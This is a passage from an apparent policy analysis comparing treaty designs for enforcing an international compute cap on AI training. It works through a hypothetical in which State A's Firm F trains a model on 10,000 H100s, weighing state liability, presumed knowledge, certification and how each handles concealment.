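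A breach is quickest to establish under the space-treaty clause. Other states need to prove only that the run took place, that it exceeded the cap and that State A was responsible for supervising Firm F. But State A is in breach even if its regulator stops the run, although a tribunal could take the regulator's conduct into account when deciding what State A owes.

Under the second design, inspectors would presume that State A had known about the cluster from the beginning. State A might rebut this by showing that customs papers described the chips as refrigeration equipment, that its own inspectors had made their required visits and that it had received no earlier tip. The rebuttal would probably fail if the grid connection application had mentioned servers. If Firm F had divided its chips among three unconnected warehouses, each would hold about 3,300, too few for the presumption to apply.

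Certification would put the most pressure on State A before the training run began. State A would have had to show that it kept a register, funded inspectors and followed up tips, and those systems might have exposed the warehouse while workers were still installing the chips. Certification is poorly targeted after a violation, because Firm F already has its 10,000 H100s and a ban on chip exports to State A would mainly hurt companies that had obeyed the law.

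If a ministry secretly ordered the run, State A is still in breach under the space-treaty clause, so nobody needs to find the order. Under the second design, the ministry could wait until the run finished on day 29, stage an inspection on day 30 and ask for leniency while keeping a copy of the model. The treaty would therefore have to let the other parties withdraw leniency, even years later, if an official or engineer revealed the order.
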